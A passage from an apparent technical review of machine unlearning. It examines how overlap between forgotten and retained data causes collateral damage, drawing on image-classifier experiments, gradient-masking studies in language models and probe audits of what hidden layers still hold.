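To extend the formula to deep networks, *Loss is Not Behavior* replaces each input with the gradient of the network's outputs with respect to its weights, taken at the retrained model. This assumes that outputs change linearly with the weights near that model, and that unlearning ends nearby. The paper also replaces the exact Hessian with the generalised Gauss-Newton matrix, which leaves out the network's own curvature. The approximation gets worse as the unlearned weights move further from the retrained ones. It is also of little use when retraining builds a different representation, and another theorem shows that deletion can require features the original network lacked.

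The first check used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and a network with one hidden layer of 24 units. For CIFAR-10, the researchers kept the features of a ResNet-18 fixed and trained only a small network on top. They compared predicted and actual output gaps for GradDiff and for two variants, NPO and SimNPO, which give forget examples less weight as their loss rises. The correlations were 0.89 to 0.98 on the forget set and 0.72 to 0.97 on retained images. The formula predicted the pattern of the gaps better than their size, and its errors were 25–84% of the actual gaps. Ignoring the retain Hessian and using plain inner products made the predictions worse. For GradDiff on random CIFAR-10 forget sets, the correlation on retained images fell from 0.82 to 0.63.

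These tests covered only a small region around the retrained model. The researchers started each unlearning run at that model and used a weak ascent, so on MNIST the weights ended only 0.0008 to 0.004 away from it, while the original weights were 3.4 to 4.1 away. In one check with the same ascent strength, they started from the original weights, as a real user would have to. GradDiff settled at a different solution, and the correlation between prediction and result was about zero. The analysis therefore explains how overlap spreads an error near the retrained model, but a hospital could not yet rely on it to predict what unlearning will do to its own network.

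A second MNIST experiment, which did start from the original weights, compared 300 runs on random forget sets with 30 runs that removed a whole digit. The typical GradDiff gap on retained outputs rose from 0.009 for random sets to 0.031 for whole digits. Most of the increase came from $e_f$, which grew 4.6-fold in size, while the two leverage measures grew only 1.6-fold and 1.3-fold. A retrained model makes few errors on a random forget set but gets everything wrong on a digit it never trained on, so ascent amplifies a much larger error when the forget set is a whole digit.

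In the same experiment, the loss was a poor guide to how closely a method matched retraining. Four methods reached nearly the same loss on the removed digit and labelled none of its images correctly, yet their gaps from the retrained outputs on the forget set ranged from 0.009 for SimNPO to 0.509 for a method that projects updates away from retained gradients. SimNPO came closest partly because its settings had almost switched off the forget term, so it mostly fine-tuned the original network on the retain set. The researchers had made their reference model the same way instead of training one from scratch. The Newton step, which is exact in linear regression, had the largest gap on the removed digit, 0.73.

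The language-model test used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and TOFU, a benchmark of invented facts. The researchers computed leverage scores from the original weights alone, in a space of 5.6 million adjustable numbers instead of the model's 1.2 billion. For retained examples, the scores correlated with how much unlearning disturbed each one, with rank correlations of 0.26 to 0.49 (1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no relation). For forget examples, the correlations were 0.14 to 0.29, except in one setting that showed no correlation. Ranking the examples by their loss or by the size of their gradient worked about as well, so the leverage calculation added little at this scale.

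### When ascent removes what both sets need

Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025), in *Ascent Fails to Forget*, trace the failures of ascent to statistical dependence between the forget set and the retain set. Randomly chosen forget sets are the simplest case. Both sets then come from the same distribution, so a retrained model's forget accuracy is close to its test accuracy. For a forget set of $|S|$ examples,

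$$\Pr\big(|\text{test accuracy}-\text{forget accuracy}|\ge\epsilon\big)\le 2e^{-2|S|\epsilon^2}.$$

With 3,000 deleted photographs, the chance of a difference of 5 points or more is below one in a million. With 50, one from each patient who withdrew consent, the bound shows only that the chance of a difference of 20 points or more is at most 3.7%.

A method that lowers accuracy on the forget set far below test accuracy therefore does not reproduce the result of retraining. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues also conclude that such a method must harm test performance. The inequality does not prove this, because it applies to a model that never trained on the forget set. A network could in principle memorise wrong labels for fifty photographs and change little else.

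Their second result shows the harm directly, in a simplified form of logistic regression with an exponential loss. Suppose some of the examples use a particular feature, all in the same way, and no other feature affects them. Let $p$ be the share of all examples that use it, $p_r$ its share of the retain set and $p_f$ its share of the forget set. The feature's weight $w$ then satisfies

$$we^{w}=\frac{p}{\lambda}\ \text{(original)},\qquad we^{w}=\frac{p_r}{\lambda}\ \text{(retrained)},\qquad we^{w}=\frac{p_r-p_f}{\lambda}\ \text{(ascent)}.$$

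The last equation describes a method that averages the loss over the retained and forget sets separately, then subtracts the forget average from the retained average. If the forget set is a tenth of the data, each forget example counts nine times as much as a retained one.

The edges of blood vessels are equally common in the old camera's photographs and in the rest. All three shares are therefore equal, so the original model already gives this feature exactly the weight that retraining would. But ascent removes the feature altogether, because $p_r-p_f$ is zero.

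If the feature is rarer in the forget set than in the retained set, ascent even moves the weight in the wrong direction. Suppose we must delete 100 of 1,000 examples, and $\lambda=0.1$. If 450 retained examples and 25 forget examples use the feature, its share rises from 47.5% to 50% after deletion. The weight is 1.30 in the original model and 1.33 after retraining, but ascent lowers it to 0.96. Stopping early does not help, because the first step already moves the weight away from the retrained value.

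Whether retraining raises or lowers the weight depends on how the regularisation is set. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues keep $\lambda$ the same while averaging over fewer examples. If the penalty instead stays fixed relative to the total loss, as in *Loss is Not Behavior*, the retrained weight is 1.27, slightly below the original. Ascent then moves the weight in the right direction but overshoots to about 0.91. Under both settings, ascent removes more than a quarter of a weight that retraining would leave almost unchanged. Ascent works better on features that are more common in the forget set, because retraining lowers their weight too.

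They also analyse two groups of examples that overlap only partly, with inputs $(1,\epsilon)$ for the retained group and $(\epsilon,1)$ for the forget group. This case has no exact solution, but their bounds guarantee harm for a range of forget-set sizes at a given correlation. The guarantee disappears as $\epsilon$ approaches zero, which is consistent with the 90° case above.

Training on the retain set afterwards may not repair the damage. In an example with 14 points at four positions, the model must forget two of the four points at one position. The best classifier for the remaining 12 points gets 11 right. Ascent on the two deleted points cancels the effect of the two retained points at the same position, so the method ignores them. The resulting boundary classifies the other ten retained points correctly but gets these two wrong. It is a local minimum, so ordinary fine-tuning cannot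 escape it. Changing the balance between ascent and descent avoids this failure, but a similar example exists for any fixed balance.

In experiments with a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, Mavrothalassitis and colleagues compared the predictions of 100 unlearned networks with those of 100 retrained ones. Most settings of gradient ascent, with or without descent on retained data, either changed the network very little or broke it. For a forget set of highly influential images, no setting produced any sign of unlearning. On an easier set, a few runs succeeded without breaking the network, but removing 0.2% of the data took about a quarter as much computation as full retraining. Some runs also appeared to forget ten random images, but only with the right learning rate and stopping time, which a user could not identify without a retrained model.

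The experiments agree with the theory but do not isolate the cause, because the forget sets differed both in how strongly they influenced the network and in how they related to the retain set. The researchers say it is still an open question which correlations do the most harm. They also warn against testing on MNIST because it has so many near-duplicate images that the original and retrained networks behave almost alike, so a method can appear to succeed by doing very little. This warning applies to the random forget sets in the MNIST tests of the leverage formula.

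### Four classes and a tetrahedron

Whole classes can separate exactly even though their features are not perpendicular. If training continues long after a network labels nearly all its training images correctly, the features of each class tend to concentrate around the class mean. The class means, measured from their common centre, form a regular simplex, which generalises the equilateral triangle and the regular tetrahedron. The classifier's weights line up with these means. This pattern is called neural collapse. The theory assumes classes of equal size, a network with ample capacity and at least $C-1$ features for $C$ classes.

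With means $v_1,\dots,v_C$ of length 1, the cosine between any two is $-1/(C-1)$. For four classes it is −1/3, an angle of about 109.5°, and the means are the corners of a tetrahedron:

$$v_1=(0,0,1),\quad v_2=(0.943,0,-0.333),\quad v_{3,4}=(-0.471,\pm0.816,-0.333).$$

To forget the first class, we set the third coordinate to zero, which removes everything along $v_1$. The first mean moves to the origin. The other three become (0.943, 0) and (−0.471, ±0.816). These have equal lengths and lie 120° apart, so they form an equilateral triangle, which is the regular simplex for three classes.

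The retained classes also keep their margins. Before the projection, an image at $v_2$ scores 1 for its own label and −1/3 for "class 3", a lead of 4/3. Afterwards the scores are 8/9 and −4/9, and the lead is still 4/3. The projection subtracts the same amount from every retained class's score because all retained classes overlap equally with the forgotten one. Clean removal here depends on this equality, even though the overlap is not zero.

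Le, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *POUR*, prove the projection result for any number of classes and turn it into two methods. POUR-P multiplies the features by

$$P=I-\frac{w_uw_u^{\top}}{\|w_u\|^2},$$

where $w_u$ is the classifier's weight vector for the forgotten class. It needs no retained data and no training. On CIFAR-10 it took accuracy on the forgotten class from 95% to zero while accuracy on the others went from 94.5% to 95.0%. On CIFAR-100 accuracy on the retained classes stayed at 77.7%. But the projection comes after the hidden layers and leaves them unchanged. An attack that used their features to detect former training images succeeded as often as before, in 57% of cases on CIFAR-10 and 62% on CIFAR-100. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* describes a similar outcome for other methods, in which only the forgotten class's classifier weights lose their alignment with its mean.

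POUR-D extends the change to the hidden layers by training a copy of the network to match the original's projected features for each forget image. The attack's success rate fell to 52% on CIFAR-10 and 46% on CIFAR-100. Accuracy on the retained classes fell by 1.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.3 points on CIFAR-100, where Le and colleagues find the classes more entangled. The theorem's guarantee covers a projection applied to features the network has already computed, but not changes to weights that all classes use.

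The proof supports calling the projection optimal only for retained classes. If each class forms a round cluster of the same size around its mean, the projected model classifies the retained classes as well as any model could. The projection moves the forgotten class's features to the origin, so the model spreads its probability evenly over the remaining labels, whereas a retrained network tends to place such images near the classes they resemble. One score measures how similar the unlearned network's features are to the retrained network's, with 1 meaning identical geometry. After POUR-D, it was 0.94 on retained CIFAR-10 images and 0.31 on forgotten ones, compared with 0.26 on forgotten images for the original network.

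Real classes may not be evenly spaced. Le and colleagues checked this by comparing the average angle between the classifier's weight vectors with the ideal angle, and found a close match. This is weak evidence, because weight vectors of equal length that sum to zero always have an average cosine of $-1/(C-1)$, even if "cat" lies much closer to "dog" than to "lorry". Suppose the cosine is 0.3 between "cat" and "dog" and −0.3 between "lorry" and each of them. Projecting out "cat" then cuts the lead of "dog" over "lorry" on a dog image from 1.30 to 1.12. Similar losses may explain their results on a task where the network labels every pixel in a photograph, and where class sizes are also very unequal. Removing cats lowered the average score on the other classes by 7.4 points and removing dogs lowered it by 6.3, while removing bicycles, chairs or bottles lowered it by 1.4 to 2.5.

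### Below the level of a class

In a fully collapsed network, Persians and tabbies labeled "cat" have the same features. Projecting out the cat mean removes both, and no projection can remove only the Persians. The same is true of a single deleted photograph, because its features equal the class mean, as do those of every retained photograph in the class.

Real networks keep some of the finer structure. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs and trained a network on the five labels until its features appeared to have collapsed. They could still recover the ten original classes by clustering the small variation that remained. A method might therefore find a direction for Persians, but neural collapse does not guarantee that this direction overlaps equally with those of other breeds, so the argument that protected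 the retained classes does not carry over. The argument does not cover the withdrawn camera either, because projecting out the mean of a disease would remove that disease for every camera in the hospital.

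## Experiments that vary the overlap

The formulas for shared features hold for simple models, or for networks very close to the retrained one. To learn whether overlap makes unlearning harder in practice, researchers have to vary the overlap and repeat the unlearning. They can make one network forget sets of images that overlap to different degrees with the remaining data, or train several networks that hold the same knowledge but share features to different degrees.

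### Forget sets with more or less overlap

In 2024, Zhao and colleagues varied the overlap by changing which images the network had to forget. They used the three shells of 3,000 images at different distances from the mean feature vector as forget sets. On CIFAR-10, the Entanglement Score rose from about 310 for the farthest shell ("low overlap") to 1,612 for the nearest ("high overlap"). They applied eight unlearning methods to each set and compared the results with a retrained network.

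Their measure of success is the tug-of-war score. Let $a_f$, $a_r$ and $a_t$ be the unlearned network's accuracy on the forget set, the retain set and held-out test images, and let a star mark the retrained network's accuracy. Then

$$\text{ToW}=(1-|a_f-a_f^*|)\,(1-|a_r-a_r^*|)\,(1-|a_t-a_t^*|).$$

The score is 1 if all three accuracies match the retrained network's. Forgetting too much or too little lowers it. The table gives the CIFAR-10 scores for six of the methods and for the original network with no unlearning.

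| Method | Low overlap | Medium overlap | High overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.944 | 0.928 | 0.759 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.952 | 0.923 | 0.908 |
| SCRUB | 0.944 | 0.939 | 0.920 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.929 | 0.887 | 0.766 |
| Ascent plus training on retained data | 0.941 | 0.920 | 0.800 |
| SalUn | 0.783 | 0.656 | 0.618 |
| Random relabelling | 0.767 | 0.663 | 0.443 |

Every method scored lower at high overlap than at low overlap on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the two relabelling methods did worst at every level of overlap. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to wrong labels spreading to neighbouring retained images.

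The accuracies behind the scores do not fit this explanation well. On the high-overlap set, SalUn still labelled 99.97% of the 42,000 retained training images correctly, missing only about 14. On the low-overlap set, where unlearning should have done less harm, it labelled only 91.4% correctly. SalUn scored low at high overlap because it forgot too much, labelling just 41% of the forget images correctly, against 77% for the retrained network. Random relabelling did harm more retained images at high overlap (8%) than at low overlap (5%), but most of the fall in its score also came from forgetting too much. On CIFAR-100, SalUn's score fell because it had hardly forgotten the high-overlap forget images. It still labelled 99% of them correctly, against 70% for the retrained network.

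A larger problem with the design is that the forget sets differ in difficulty as well as overlap, as the "no unlearning" row indicates. The original network labels all its training images correctly, so its score in that row is roughly the retrained network's accuracy on the forget set. That accuracy was 95% for the low-overlap set, 94% for the medium one and 77% for the high one. On Tiny ImageNet, it fell from 92% to 63% and then to 38%. So a network often misclassifies images near the overall mean unless it has trained on them, probably because they lie between the clusters of different classes. Their average memorisation score on CIFAR-10 was 0.39, compared with 0.08 for the images farthest from the mean.

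Distance from the mean changes how typical the images are as well as how much they overlap with the rest. At low overlap, the original network already behaves almost like the retrained one, so a method can score well by leaving the network unchanged, while at high overlap the method has more to change. Fine-tuning scored lower on the high-overlap set than on the low-overlap set, but it beat leaving the network unchanged by 0.15 at high overlap and by less than 0.01 at low overlap.

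Some of the results on Tiny ImageNet look like damage from shared features. As overlap rose, gradient ascent's retain accuracy fell from 99% to 80% and SalUn's from nearly 100% to 82%. However, the researchers tuned each method separately for each forget set to get the best tug-of-war score. When the original network is already close to the target, the best setting unlearns only weakly. With SalUn's best setting at low overlap, the network still labelled every forget image correctly. The extra damage at high overlap may therefore come partly from stronger unlearning.

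### The separate effect of memorisation

Zhao and colleagues also chose forget sets by memorisation score, taking the 3,000 images with the lowest scores, the 3,000 nearest to 0.5 and the 3,000 with the highest. On CIFAR-10, the original network, with no unlearning, scored 0.988, 0.723 and 0.231 on these sets. Most methods did worse as memorisation rose, and fine-tuning fell from 0.933 to 0.760. Relabelling did better as memorisation rose, with SalUn scoring 0.774 on the least memorised images and 0.886 on the most memorised, because a retrained network also gets most of the highly memorised images wrong.

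These sets overlap with the retain set far more than the earlier ones do, as measured by the Entanglement Score. The least memorised set scored about 21,000, thirteen times as high as the "high overlap" set, yet it needed no unlearning. The most memorised set had the lowest score of the three, about 15,000, and was the hardest for most methods. A request with a high overlap score is therefore not always difficult when the goal is to match the retrained network.

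A real request is likely to mix ordinary and unusual examples. Zhao and colleagues therefore built a forget set with 1,000 images from each level of memorisation and unlearned it in three steps, choosing a method for each level. On CIFAR-10, they left the least memorised images alone, used fine-tuning on the middle group and used SalUn on the most memorised. The final network scored 0.965, compared with 0.849 for fine-tuning, the best method when applied to the whole set at once.

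Fine-tuning in three steps on the memorisation groups scored 0.937, but on random thirds it scored 0.712, which is worse than a single pass. The gain therefore came from grouping similar examples together. The same grouping raised SalUn's score from 0.731 to 0.887, because the later steps reversed its excessive forgetting of ordinary images.

Computing exact memorisation scores requires training many networks, which unlearning is meant to avoid. The network's confidence in each image's label, averaged over training, can be used instead. Lower confidence went with higher memorisation (the correlation was −0.80 on CIFAR-10 and −0.91 on CIFAR-100), and this measure took 17% and 8% as much computation as retraining. Zhao and colleagues did not try splitting a forget set by overlap, so this success is evidence only about memorisation.

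### Damage near the forgotten examples

Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, compared the unlearned and retrained networks image by image, because an average over the whole retain set can hide damage. They counted only harm that retraining would not have caused. When they removed the digit 9 from a network trained on MNIST, the digits whose features were closest to those of 9 lost the most accuracy, under both gradient ascent and random relabelling.

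They also removed half of the pictures of couches from a ResNet-56 trained on CIFAR-100. A network retrained without those pictures labelled 99.7% of the remaining training couches correctly. It labelled 47% of the removed couches correctly, close to its 50% on couches in the test set. The table shows how far each unlearning method's results were from those of the retrained network, in percentage points.

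| Method | All retained images | Retained couches | Test couches | Removed couches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | −1.3 | −33.1 | −18.6 | +21.2 |
| Influence unlearning | −0.3 | −25.0 | −17.6 | +23.1 |
| SalUn | −5.6 | −18.5 | −6.6 | +19.8 |
| Random relabelling | −5.3 | −11.4 | +0.6 | +25.8 |
| Fine-tuning | −5.8 | −4.5 | +9.0 | +31.6 |

Influence unlearning estimates how each example shaped the weights and subtracts that effect. It did little damage on average, but the model stopped recognizing a quarter of the retained couches. With gradient ascent, the model forgot too few of the removed couches and got worse at recognizing the retained ones. Its accuracy was nearly the same on both halves of the class, at 69% on the removed couches and 67% on the retained ones. Fine-tuning doesn't use the forget set, and it did no more damage to couches than to other images.

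The retained couches make up only about 0.5% of the retain set, so they account for roughly an eighth of the accuracy that gradient ascent lost overall, and the rest was lost on other classes. When Dolgova and Stich grouped images by how similar their features were to those of the removed couches, the most similar groups lost the most accuracy. They found the same pattern with five other classes, when they removed 90% of a class, and in a different type of network trained on photographs of house numbers.

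Their theory gives a reason for the pattern. Suppose gradient ascent acts on a single forgotten example $x_f$ in linear regression, without any training on retained data. The extra loss on a retained example $x_q$, compared with retraining, is then approximately

$$c\,\sigma^2\,(x_q\cdot x_f)^2,$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the noise in the data and $c$ does not depend on $x_q$. If all features have length 1, an example with a cosine of 0.9 to the forgotten one suffers nine times as much as one with a cosine of 0.3. Near-copies suffer most, unlike in the GradDiff example with one retained and one forgotten input, where damage peaked at an angle of about 60°. GradDiff keeps training on the retained examples, and this protects a near-copy. Here nothing does.

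Dolgova and Stich analysed random relabelling combined with training on the whole retain set, in a logistic regression with enough features to fit every example. In the long run, the unlearned model agrees with the retrained one on every retained training example, but not necessarily on new ones. Suppose a new photograph's features are the average of a retained photograph's and a forgotten one's, and the retrained model gives both of those photographs a score of 2. It then gives the new photograph a 2 as well. Random labels push the forgotten photograph's score to 0, so the unlearned model gives the new one only a 1.

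A hospital could therefore check its network on every retained photograph, find nothing wrong and still get worse results for new patients. An experiment with different labels for the forgotten images is consistent with this. Dolgova and Stich trained a small second network, a "local teacher", on the retained images closest to the forget set. They used its predictions as labels for the removed couches while continuing to train the main network on retained data. The teacher classified 48% of the removed couches as couches, almost exactly the same rate as the retrained network. The unlearned network ended within 6 points of the retrained one on the removed couches and lost only 2 points on the retained ones.

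A teacher trained on randomly chosen retained images recognised almost none of the removed couches, so it supplied wrong labels. Accuracy on the retained couches was 98%, compared with 97% with the local teacher. Accuracy on test couches was 38%, compared with 43% with the local teacher and 50% after retraining. The theory predicts this pattern, but the 5-point difference between the teachers is only about as large as the variation between runs. The method also depends on the images in the forget set resembling one another. Deleting dissimilar images might require several teachers.

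Similar effects appear in language models. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) reports that unlearning changed the model's answers most on the retained texts whose hidden features were closest to those of the forget set. *Unlearning in- vs. out-of-distribution data in LLMs under gradient-based method* (2024) found that unlearning also weakened the model's memory of similar training examples but had no significant effect on similar texts from outside the training data, so the damage there may have depended more on memorisation than on similarity. Memorisation cannot fully explain the damage in image classifiers, however, because in the couch experiment gradient ascent left accuracy on test images of couches almost 19 points below the retrained network's. Cheng and colleagues designed a two-stage method to protect data close to the forget set.

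### Keeping knowledge apart during training

A cleaner test would keep the data the same and vary how much the network shares between the data to be forgotten and the rest. This requires some control over where the network stores what it learns. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) gives a method for this. Training normally sends an error signal from the output back through all the layers, and every weight changes in response. Gradient routing blocks or weakens this signal along chosen paths, depending on which example the network is processing, so the owner can decide which part of the network learns from which data.

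Cloud and colleagues first tried it on a network that compresses a handwritten digit into 32 numbers and redraws it from them. They let the digits 0–4 train only the first half of the 32 numbers and the digits 5–9 only the second half. To check the split, they trained another network to redraw all ten digits from the second half alone. Its average error was 0.08 for the digits 5–9 and 0.32 for the digits 0–4, and it drew nearly the same blur for every image of a 0–4 digit.

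Networks do not separate digits like this by themselves. When Cloud and colleagues trained an ordinary version on 5–9 only, the 32 numbers worked equally well for redrawing 0–4, with an error of 0.08 for both groups. The two sets of digits are made of the same strokes. The researchers needed both the routing and a penalty that pushes unneeded numbers towards zero to get a clean split. They also split the features of a CIFAR-100 classifier between two groups of 50 classes. The split worked, but accuracy on held-out images fell considerably, which they attribute to the routing rather than the penalty. A network that cannot share features between classes loses any accuracy that sharing had provided.

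*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) describes selective gradient masking, a later version for language models. These models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and learn to predict the next one. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information between tokens, and hidden units, which process each token separately. The researchers reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units in every layer for biology knowledge. Training then treats three kinds of text differently.

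| Text | Computing the prediction | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Biology articles | The whole network takes part | Only the biology part |
| A random 10% of other articles | The biology part is switched off | Only the rest |
| The remaining 90% | The whole network takes part | All |

For a biology article, the procedure computes the gradient for every weight, then sets it to zero outside the biology part before updating the weights. The articles processed with the biology part switched off train the rest of the network to work without it. After training, Shilov and colleagues deleted the biology part by setting its weights to zero. The earlier version of gradient routing blocked the signal as it passed between layers, which distorted the gradients of the remaining weights and still let some biology text change weights outside the biology part.

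Both papers report an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Once the reserved part has learned some biology, it also helps to predict unlabelled biology text. This leaves less error for the other weights to correct, so they learn less from that text. Shilov and colleagues measured the effect by removing Spanish from a small model trained on English and Spanish stories. They left 20% of the Spanish text unlabelled, about 144 million tokens. After deletion, the model retained as much Spanish as an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000 tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled text. This percentage fell as model size increased from 8 million to 64 million weights.

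To test the removal of biology knowledge, the researchers trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia. At the same loss on general topics, the model had a higher loss on biology after deletion than a model trained without biology articles. Its biology loss was also higher than that of a model trained without biology, medicine, chemistry or environmental articles, probably because articles on other subjects contain biology too. The method needed 5 to 6% more computation to reach the same general performance. When retrained on biology, the model took 350 steps to regain the level of an ordinary model, compared with 50 for a model treated with RMU, a common unlearning method. These models are far smaller than current commercial ones, and the researchers measured losses on text rather than testing what the models can do.

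A hospital that records which camera took each photograph could in principle reserve part of a new network for each camera. Neither paper tried this, and the CIFAR-100 result suggests that diagnosis would get worse if the cameras could no longer share features for vessel edges. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) worked with a language model that was already trained, moving biological knowledge into newly added parts and then deleting them. This cut accuracy on a test of hazardous biology by 48 points and general accuracy by less than 3.

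### Six models and one request

In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) used masking to vary overlap rather than to delete data. They trained six language models, each with 254 million weights, on the same 3.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia. One model was trained without masking, and the others used masking for the last 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% of the steps. Mixing masked and ordinary steps at random would have been less useful, because absorption would have produced a lot of separation even with few masked steps.

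The forget set was the biology articles, which made up 3.7% of the text. The adjacent set was articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment, and the retain set was everything else. After training, the biology part stayed in place, and the unlearning methods received no information about where it was.

To check that masking had worked, the researchers took 1,024 texts for each comparison and averaged each text's last-layer features into a vector of length 1. They compared the sets using the Entanglement Score, MMD and the sliced Wasserstein distance. Biology moved away from the other topics on all three measures as masking increased. Most of the change came between 40% and 60% masking, so the models fell into two groups of three.

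The distance between the retain and adjacent sets should have stayed the same, since masking treated them alike. It also grew, but only a quarter to a third as much as the distance between biology and the retain set. Wybitul and colleagues suspect absorption again, because medical and environmental articles contain unlabeled biology.

They then used three unlearning methods on each model. Let $L_r$ be the loss on retained text, $\theta_0$ the original weights and $m$ the number of weights. Weighted gradient ascent and weight divergence regularisation minimise, respectively,

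$$L_r-\lambda\,\tilde L_f\qquad\text{and}\qquad L_r-\lambda\,\frac{\|\theta-\theta_0\|}{\sqrt{m}}.$$

Here $\tilde L_f$ is the loss on biology text, with more weight on tokens that the model predicts confidently. The second method uses no biology text. It moves the weights as far as possible from where they started and relies on the retained text to preserve everything else. The third method, RMU, pushes one layer's hidden features for biology text towards random directions while holding those for retained text in place.

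For each model and method, the researchers tried four to six settings with five random seeds and recorded how much the losses on biology and on retained text rose. They compared the models at the point where the biology loss had risen by 0.4, meaning the probability of the correct next token had fallen by about a third on average. A run stopped once the biology loss slightly exceeded that of a model trained without biology articles, because any further rise would reflect general damage instead of forgetting.

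With weighted gradient ascent, the loss on retained text rose about four times as much in the model without masking as in the three most separated models. The models again formed two groups. With RMU, the difference was also fourfold, although the model with 20% masking did about as well as the most separated ones. With weight divergence regularisation, the difference was only 1.3-fold and the error ranges overlapped, so this result is weak evidence by itself.

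The choice of method mattered more than the overlap did. RMU's effect on retained text was about a hundred times smaller than that of weight divergence regularisation, so a fourfold reduction in RMU's effect is small in absolute terms. But RMU may affect retained text so little because its forgetting is shallow, since Shilov and colleagues quickly restored the model's biology knowledge after using it.

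The adjacent topics were a harder test, because they lie closest to biology and none of the methods trained on them. Weighted gradient ascent again did about four times as much damage to the model without masking as to the separated ones. The models ranked in the same order under weight divergence regularisation, but their error ranges overlapped. RMU produced no clear order, possibly because the damage was too small to tell the models apart.

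### What the two designs can show about cause

Zhao and colleagues kept the network fixed and varied the data to be forgotten. Each forget set has its own retrained network as the target, so the target changed along with the overlap. The average memorisation score changed too. Their results show that some forget sets are harder to unlearn than others, but not whether shared features are the reason. A better experiment would match the forget sets on memorisation and vary only the overlap. It would also report retain accuracy at equal forgetting, so that damage from stronger unlearning settings would not be mistaken for damage from overlap.

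Dolgova and Stich avoid part of this problem by comparing retained images within a single unlearning run. The forget set, method and settings are the same for all of these images, so if some are harmed more than others, the cause must be differences between the images themselves. The retained couches share both a label and many features with the removed ones, but the digits near 9 were also harmed, and they have their own labels. These experiments show which retained images are harmed, but they do not establish that unlearning would do less damage in a network with less overlap.

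Wybitul and colleagues test whether overlap causes collateral damage by applying the same methods to the same unlearning request in six models with different amounts of masking. They call their result direct evidence that overlap is one of the causes, but note that masking may change other properties of a model too. One such property is where knowledge is stored. Masking was designed to put biology in a known small part of the network, and knowledge in one place may be easier to remove whether or not its features overlap with others. The models also started with different losses. The more heavily masked ones probably knew less biology, since only a small part of each could learn it, so a 0.4 rise in loss may not mean the same amount of forgetting in each model.

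Only one model was trained at each level of masking, and the five seeds varied only the unlearning, so the error ranges leave out differences between training runs. A natural control would be to mask a random 3.7% of the articles instead of the biology articles. If removing biology then did as much damage as in the ordinary model, the masked training steps alone could not explain the fourfold reduction. This control would still not distinguish the effect of separate features from that of separate storage. That would require models that concentrate biology in a few weights but leave its features mixed with those of other topics.

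## What hidden layers still hold after unlearning

A network can stop labelling airplanes correctly while its hidden layers still compute the features needed to recognise them. Forget accuracy cannot detect this, as Seo and colleagues showed by retraining only the final classifier. Several groups have therefore tested the features directly. They freeze the unlearned network's weights and run labelled images through it, including images of the forgotten class. They then train a linear probe to predict the labels from the features $h(x)$. If the probe labels new airplane images correctly, the features still distinguish airplanes from other classes.

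### Why the audit needs a retrained network

A high probe score is weak evidence by itself. Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that probes can give plausible results even for networks with random weights. Their title refers to a 2009 experiment in which standard analysis found apparent signs of social emotion in a dead salmon's brain scan. The probe also learns from its own training data, which in *An Illusion of Unlearning?* is the full dataset, including thousands of pictures of the forgotten class.

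The natural comparison is the same probe on a retrained model. A network that never trained on airplanes may still have learned about wings from birds and about metal hulls from ships. On CIFAR-10, the probe correctly labelled 77% of the forgotten class using a retrained model's features, compared with 94% using the original's. Yu and colleagues therefore define the forgetting gap as

$$\Delta=\text{probe accuracy (unlearned)}-\text{probe accuracy (retrained)}.$$

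A positive gap means that the features hold more information about the forgotten class than they would after retraining. This audit's probe scores are not comparable with those in *An Illusion of Unlearning?* because the probe in that paper chooses among all the classes, while this one only has to tell forgotten images from retained ones, so guessing gives 50%.

A probe can classify the forgotten data more accurately from the retrained model's features than from the original model's. When the forget set was one class of CIFAR-100, the probe labelled 85% of that class correctly with retrained features and 75% with the original ones. One possible reason is that retained training images form tight clusters in a retrained network, so the probe learns to assign anything outside those clusters to the forgotten class. It would then also mislabel some retained test images. This happened on CIFAR-10,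 where accuracy on the retained classes was 95% with the retrained model's own classifier and 90% with the probe.

### Forgetting in the classifier alone

*An Illusion of Unlearning?* used random relabelling to make a ResNet-18 forget the airplanes in CIFAR-10, and probed its features as unlearning went on. Forget accuracy dropped to nearly zero within the first few updates, but probe accuracy barely changed throughout.

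They repeated the audit with other unlearning methods and with three classes removed at once. One of the methods, UNSIR, damages the network with noise and then repairs it. Each unlearned network in the table, using its own classifier, labelled less than 1% of the forgotten images correctly.

| Network | Probe accuracy, one class forgotten | Probe accuracy, three classes forgotten |
|---|---|---|
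| Original | 94% | 94% |
| Retrained | 77% | 67% |
| Random relabelling | 92% | 90% |
| SalUn | 93% | 90% |
| UNSIR | 85% | 71% |
| SCRUB | 75% | 78% |
| Ascent plus training on retained data | 67% | 74% |

After relabelling, the features were nearly as informative as before. But when one class was forgotten, SCRUB and gradient ascent left less information about it in the features than retraining, so the criticism that unlearning leaves hidden knowledge does not apply to them in that case. When three classes were forgotten, every method left more than retraining. The same was true for ten classes of CIFAR-100 and for one and twenty classes of Tiny ImageNet. For a single CIFAR-100 class, every method scored below the retrained model's unusually high 85%.

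A network can misclassify images of a class even when that class's features have not moved. Suppose the features of four classes have collapsed to their means $v_i$, which sit at the corners of a regular tetrahedron, so $v_i\cdot v_j=-1/3$ for $i\neq j$. The researchers prove that if the features stay fixed, gradient ascent turns the forgotten class's weights away from its mean and tilts the other classes' weights slightly towards it. For example, let the new weights be $-0.5\,v_1$ for the forgotten class and $0.9\,v_i+0.1\,v_1$ for each retained class. A forgotten image then scores −0.5 for its own label and −0.2 for each of the others, so the network misclassifies it. An image of class 2 still scores 0.87 for its own label and at most 0.17 for any other.

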